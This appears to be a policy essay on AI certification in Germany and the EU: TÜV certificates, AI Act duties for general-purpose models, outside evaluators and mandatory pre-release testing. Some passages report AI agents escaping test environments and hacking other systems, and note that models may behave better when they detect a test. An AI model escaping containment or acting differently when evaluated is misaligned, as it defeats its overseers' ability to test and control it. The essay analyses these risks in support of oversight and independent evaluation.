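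Kutz and colleagues conducted eight interviews with people who work on AI applications in various industries. The interviewees did not oppose certification as such, but they wanted the process to be feasible and transparent, to leave room for innovation, and to give authorities and institutions clear roles. Eight interviews cannot represent German business, but these wishes are plausible, and late standards make the process at least less feasible and less transparent.

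### The joint TÜV certificate

The TÜV companies want to fill part of this gap with a joint voluntary certificate. In September, the TÜV-Verband announced a launch for the end of 2026, but that has slipped slightly. According to its press release of 26 November, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, the heads of the TÜV organisations formally launched the programme at a conference in Berlin that day, but regular operation begins in 2027. As of early December 2026, the certificate is not yet on the market.

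The three pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, whose name suggests nursing care. The association says its own pilot ended successfully. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reports that the final criteria will still incorporate lessons from the pilots. TÜV AI.Lab developed the procedures, so the programme is the clearest case so far of Weindauer's lab turning its research into something its owners can sell.

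A company can choose among three certificates according to where it uses the system and what could go wrong. The descriptions below follow Hesse. The right-hand column applies them to the CV tool and is an inference.

| Certificate | What the tester checks | For a CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements, for systems outside the high-risk area | Not available, because the tool is high-risk |
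| AI Risk Coverage | The specific risks of the use, and how the provider limits them, from documents and on-site visits | Would examine the provider's plan against discrimination |
| AI Assurance | In addition, selected properties of the system itself, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs | Could measure the gap between men and women, if fairness is among the selected properties |

The difference between the last two matters most. In AI Risk Coverage, a tester looks at what the provider has done about a risk, while in AI Assurance the tester also runs the system and checks its output. A provider might have an excellent written procedure against discrimination and a tool that discriminates anyway, and only AI Assurance is likely to reveal this.

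Such a certificate would show that an outsider examined a particular system, for a particular use, against criteria that the TÜV companies wrote. That has some value to a buyer who would otherwise have only the seller's word. Hesse acknowledges that the certificate would not show that the system makes no mistakes. A voluntary certificate also does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so the provider of a CV tool would still have to complete its own assessment under the Act. Hesse does not say how long a certificate would be valid or which updates would require a new test, so the problem of changing systems remains.

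The shared TÜV name could also cause trouble, because people who trust it may not ask which of three certificates a product has. In a forsa survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over, which Hesse reports from a TÜV study, 55 percent said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, and only 6 percent said manufacturers. Hesse argues that a certificate must make clear what the tester examined. For the CV tool, that would mean printing the measure and the threshold, not just the word "fairness".

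TÜV AUSTRIA already sells a rival service through TRUSTIFAI, which it owns with the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University Linz. TRUSTIFAI offers a first assessment, technical inspections and a certificate that TÜV AUSTRIA issues. Ten days after the September announcement, and apparently in reply to the Germans, its managing director, Michael Weberberger, said in a press release in APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) that companies need not wait for future certification programmes or finished standards.

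The Austrian catalogue has three pillars: secure software development, "functional trustworthiness", and guidelines on ethics and data protection. In slides that appear to date from spring 2023, TÜV AUSTRIA defined functional trustworthiness as everything that depends directly on the function the machine has learned from its data. It also considered human oversight and record-keeping important, but less so than the statistical quality of that function. The catalogue therefore sets minimum requirements that depend on the risk, and calls for statistical tests on independent data samples.

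According to the published descriptions, TÜV AUSTRIA treats statistical testing as a central part of its method, whereas the German programme adds tests of the system's own properties only with AI Assurance. The Austrian approach looks stronger for the CV tool, because discrimination is a statistical pattern that is hard to rule out from documents alone. The German approach may better suit a small firm with a harmless product, which can buy a basic check without paying for a statistical trial. A closer comparison has to wait for the final German criteria, especially their sample sizes and thresholds.

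## Who should test general-purpose and frontier models

Companies that sell CV-ranking tools often do not train the underlying model themselves. They may rent one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and add their own instructions and a database of applicants. Because such a model has no single stated purpose to test it against, the AI Act has separate rules for it, which do not include certification by a notified body.

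### What the Act requires of model providers

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025. TÜV Nord's *More transparency* (2025), a guide published two days earlier, announced them with the words "ChatGPT & Co. under obligation". Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. The seller of the CV tool needs this last item most, since it can hardly check its product for bias if it knows nothing about the model inside. Open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

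A model normally falls into the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The threshold is convenient because the developer knows the number before any testing, but it is crude because a smaller model with better training can be more dangerous than a larger one. The Commission can therefore add models below the threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group.

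Providers in this group must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Morgenthaler (2025), in *Pflichten für KI-Modelle*, describes the AI Act as product regulation, a label that fits tumour-detection software better than the model behind a chatbot. The chatbot model's provider needs no conformity assessment or notified body, and the model gets no CE mark. National authorities also have little role. An expert quoted by the Science Media Center, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, pointed out that the Commission's AI Office remains responsible for the rules on general-purpose models, even though Germany is setting up its own supervision for the rest of the Act.

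### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Act does not spell out how to evaluate a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives much more detail. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

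The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In addition to doing their own testing, signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and the means to keep information confidential.

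A provider may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the provider looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call, and found none. The provider must then treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

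The exception for similar models makes sense, because a slightly cheaper version of an existing chatbot doesn't need a new biosecurity study, but the provider itself decides whether the models are similar. The exception for providers that can't find an outside tester is more problematic. Few organisations can do this work, and a provider that would rather avoid an outside test has little reason to search hard. The AI Office receives a report on the model and can question both decisions later, but it doesn't have to approve the report before release.

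Neither Weindauer nor the lab seems to have taken a public position on the Code. The slides from her 2024 session with von Janowski, which the German standards institute DIN hosts, give August 2025 as the start of the rules for general-purpose models, but the slides predate the Code by ten months.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents and require access to a model, if necessary to its source code, to evaluate it directly or through independent experts. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine, which The Next Web reported that month, is 3 percent of global turnover, the same as for breaking the high-risk rules. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that would be 600 million.

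| | Notified body (high-risk system) | Outside evaluator (Code of Practice) | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | Usually the provider | The provider | The Commission |
| When | Before sale | Normally before release | When documents leave doubts, or a systemic risk needs investigating |
| Possible outcome | A certificate or a refusal | Findings for the provider's own risk assessment | Orders, market restrictions or a fine |

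The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using other software) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

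Some lawyers quoted there argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. They have a point, because the Act mostly regulates what companies put on the market, and a model in a test environment isn't there yet. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and a provider can hardly assess the risks of a model it plans to sell without examining its behavior in tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have much less power over accidents that happen before release, however strict the release rules become.

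### The TÜV proposals

In April 2024, before the Act came into force, researchers at ZEW, an economics institute in Mannheim, proposed conditions for testing models with systemic risk, which in the institute's view included GPT-4 (*So soll risikoreiche generative KI geprüft werden*, 2024). TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a February 2026 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, listed tests of general-purpose models among the points on which the association of TÜV companies wanted clear rules.

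The demand was much more specific by 17 September, when the news report *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) described a call for independent safety tests of language models like ChatGPT before they go on sale. Under this demand, involving testers only during development would not be enough. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who tests it earlier may be testing a version that customers never get.

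Four days later the TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of especially powerful models before they reach the market, run by public authorities or by independent testing organisations with a public mandate. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, cited recent security incidents as the reason. The association also asked for more resources for the AI Office and for Germany's new AI safety and security institute in Berlin, and wanted international agreements to lead to binding safety rules.

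The public mandate is the best part of this proposal because it could stop developers from choosing their own testers. How much it helps would still depend on who pays the testers and whether a tester that fails a model can expect another assignment.

In early November the TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab set out a fuller scheme in a joint white paper. They want Europe to be able to judge the risks of powerful models for itself, including models from abroad. According to the association, the paper also demands an internationally binding safety framework.

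According to "Manage it", evaluators would examine a model during development, before release and while it is in use. They would look at what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and the conditions in which people use it. For AI in industrial plants, transport or energy supply, independent testing organisations would add their knowledge of the sector.

A company that runs a regional power grid might want an AI agent to plan maintenance (this example is not from the white paper). During development, evaluators could test whether the model is good at attacking industrial control systems. Before release, they could check whether its safeguards stop it from doing so on request. Neither test would show whether the agent might cut power to a hospital because a maintenance log contains a wrong number. To assess that risk, somebody has to know which switches the agent can operate, which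 of them a person must confirm, and what the grid does when two lines fail at once. After the agent starts work, somebody also has to notice if the operator gives it more permissions than it had in the test.

An engineer who has inspected substations for twenty years is better placed to ask those questions than a specialist in language models. This is the strongest argument the lab and the association have, and it would hold even if TÜV inspectors never evaluated a frontier model.

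### Skills and access

The TÜV companies have some experience with language models. At an annual press conference, TÜV Nord announced plans to develop test methods for them, according to heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs*. Stenkamp, the chief executive who presented those plans, now demands mandatory tests as president of the association. TÜV Rheinland's *KI-Systeme effektiv absichern* (2025) promotes penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, for companies that use language models in chatbots, assistants and automated decisions.

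These services are useful, but they mostly concern what a customer has built around a model. Testing whether the model itself could help someone make a pathogen more contagious requires biologists who know which steps are difficult, a safe way to measure how much the model helps, and secrecy, because a list of the model's best answers would be dangerous. For cyberattacks, testers build a simulated company network and let the model try to take it over. TÜV companies could hire people for this work, and they already employ security testers, but they seem to have no public record of evaluating frontier models before release.

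Testers also need more access than customers get. A model will often refuse a dangerous request from a tester who uses it as customers do. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked, but it is little evidence of what the model could do if somebody got around them. To find out, the tester needs a version without the safeguards. The tester may also need the model's written reasoning, because a model that detects a test might behave better than usual. Developers closely guard versions without safeguards, and they have reason to be more willing to share them with a government institute that can protect secrets than with a firm that also works for their competitors.

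Britain has such an institute, the AI Security Institute, which has tested leading developers' models before release with the developers' agreement. In June 2026 Bitkom, the digital industry association where Weindauer once headed policy, called for a German counterpart. Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026) described its purpose as helping the government understand what modern AI systems can do and spot risks early. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) argued that Germany was not adequately prepared and that the government did not understand frontier models in enough detail. It cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

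Germany's National Security Council has since decided to set up an institute. The TÜV-Verband welcomed the decision and asked for close ties between research and practice. Such ties would benefit its members, who could provide the practical expertise. The request is still sensible, because an institute that understood the model but not substations would miss half of the risk in the grid example.

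It would be reasonable for the public institutes and specialist evaluators to test models for dangerous capabilities, and for TÜV companies to test the systems that businesses build on those models, especially in sectors the companies already inspect. The institutes could share what they learn about a model's weaknesses, so that the inspector at the grid company knows what to try. This would give the TÜV companies less work than a general mandate to test frontier models, but they could start on it with the people they have.

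### What a pass before release is worth

Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie gut KI ist* asked whether chatbots will ever get a TÜV sticker like the one on German number plates. Updates are one obstacle, and another is that the companies using a model keep changing what it is connected to and how it runs. They link it to email, give it a password, let it run for hours and set up twenty copies that share the work.

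All of this changes what the model can do without changing the model itself. An agent with access to the server can delete the customer database by running a faulty command that a chatbot would only have displayed. Thomas Doms, managing director of TÜV AUSTRIA's testing partner TRUSTIFAI, drew the same conclusion from a security incident during an AI evaluation. He argued in TÜV Austria's *Cybersecurity Incident During AI Evaluation Highlights the Importance of Independent AI Assurance* that "it is no longer enough to evaluate individual models" and that the trustworthiness of the whole system matters most. His argument is right, although he has a commercial interest in it because he sells tests of whole systems.

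A test before release can still catch a model that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. If a model gives a beginner working instructions for a nerve agent, the grid company's setup doesn't matter. For such risks, it makes sense to hold the model back until the test is finished, because nobody can take the instructions back afterwards. For most other risks, a pass would be closer to a permit to start that needs regular renewal.

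Time is the practical difficulty. The Code treats about 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations. A developer that releases a new version every three weeks would have a second model waiting before the evaluators had finished the first. Testing every version in full is therefore unrealistic, and the rules would have to define which changes are large enough to need a new test. The Code already requires providers to update their reports when they have reason to think the risk has changed materially. A mandatory regime would need a similar threshold, but someone other than the developer would have to decide whether an update meets it.

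### What Europe can require of foreign developers

The most capable models come from American companies, and the best ones with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are Chinese. The AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it trained them. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless their models are open source and carry no systemic risk. The EU could require a test on the same basis, as it already does for foreign manufacturers of medical devices.

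Europe has a lot of leverage because it controls access to its market, but that leverage has limits. A developer can release a model in the United States first and bring it to Europe months later, so the test would delay European companies' access to it. If the weights are public, the Commission can act against the provider but cannot delete copies already downloaded. And a company that uses a new model only inside its laboratory in California isn't selling it in Europe, though an agent that escapes from that laboratory could attack a European hospital as easily as an American one.

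That is a good reason for the binding international framework that the lab and the association want. The framework is also the part of their proposal they can influence least, because it depends mainly on the US and Chinese governments.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed going further than the TÜV organisations in some respects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause.

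The September demands focus on when a model goes on sale. Amodei would also control the earlier stages of training and internal use by the developer, where a European market rule has the least effect. Evaluators inside the laboratory would also be more likely to see the versions without safeguards. His plan is weaker in the case of the grid company, because testing the developer does not show whether a customer has connected the model to the wrong switches.

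David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often so that only established companies can afford to comply. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic already has large safety teams. A law modelled on their current work would cost the company little, while a start-up would have to hire a department.

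But the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A power to block training or a forced wait of two or three months could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. A high threshold would also protect most newcomers, since a start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model would not have to pay for testing one. Sacks would have a stronger case if the law applied to small developers, or if the largest companies wrote the test criteria.

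The TÜV companies earn money from the tests and Anthropic earns it from the models, but both can have an interest in mandatory testing, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The burden on newcomers would depend on details such as the fee, the length of the queue and the number of organisations allowed to test, and neither side has an obvious incentive to keep that burden low.
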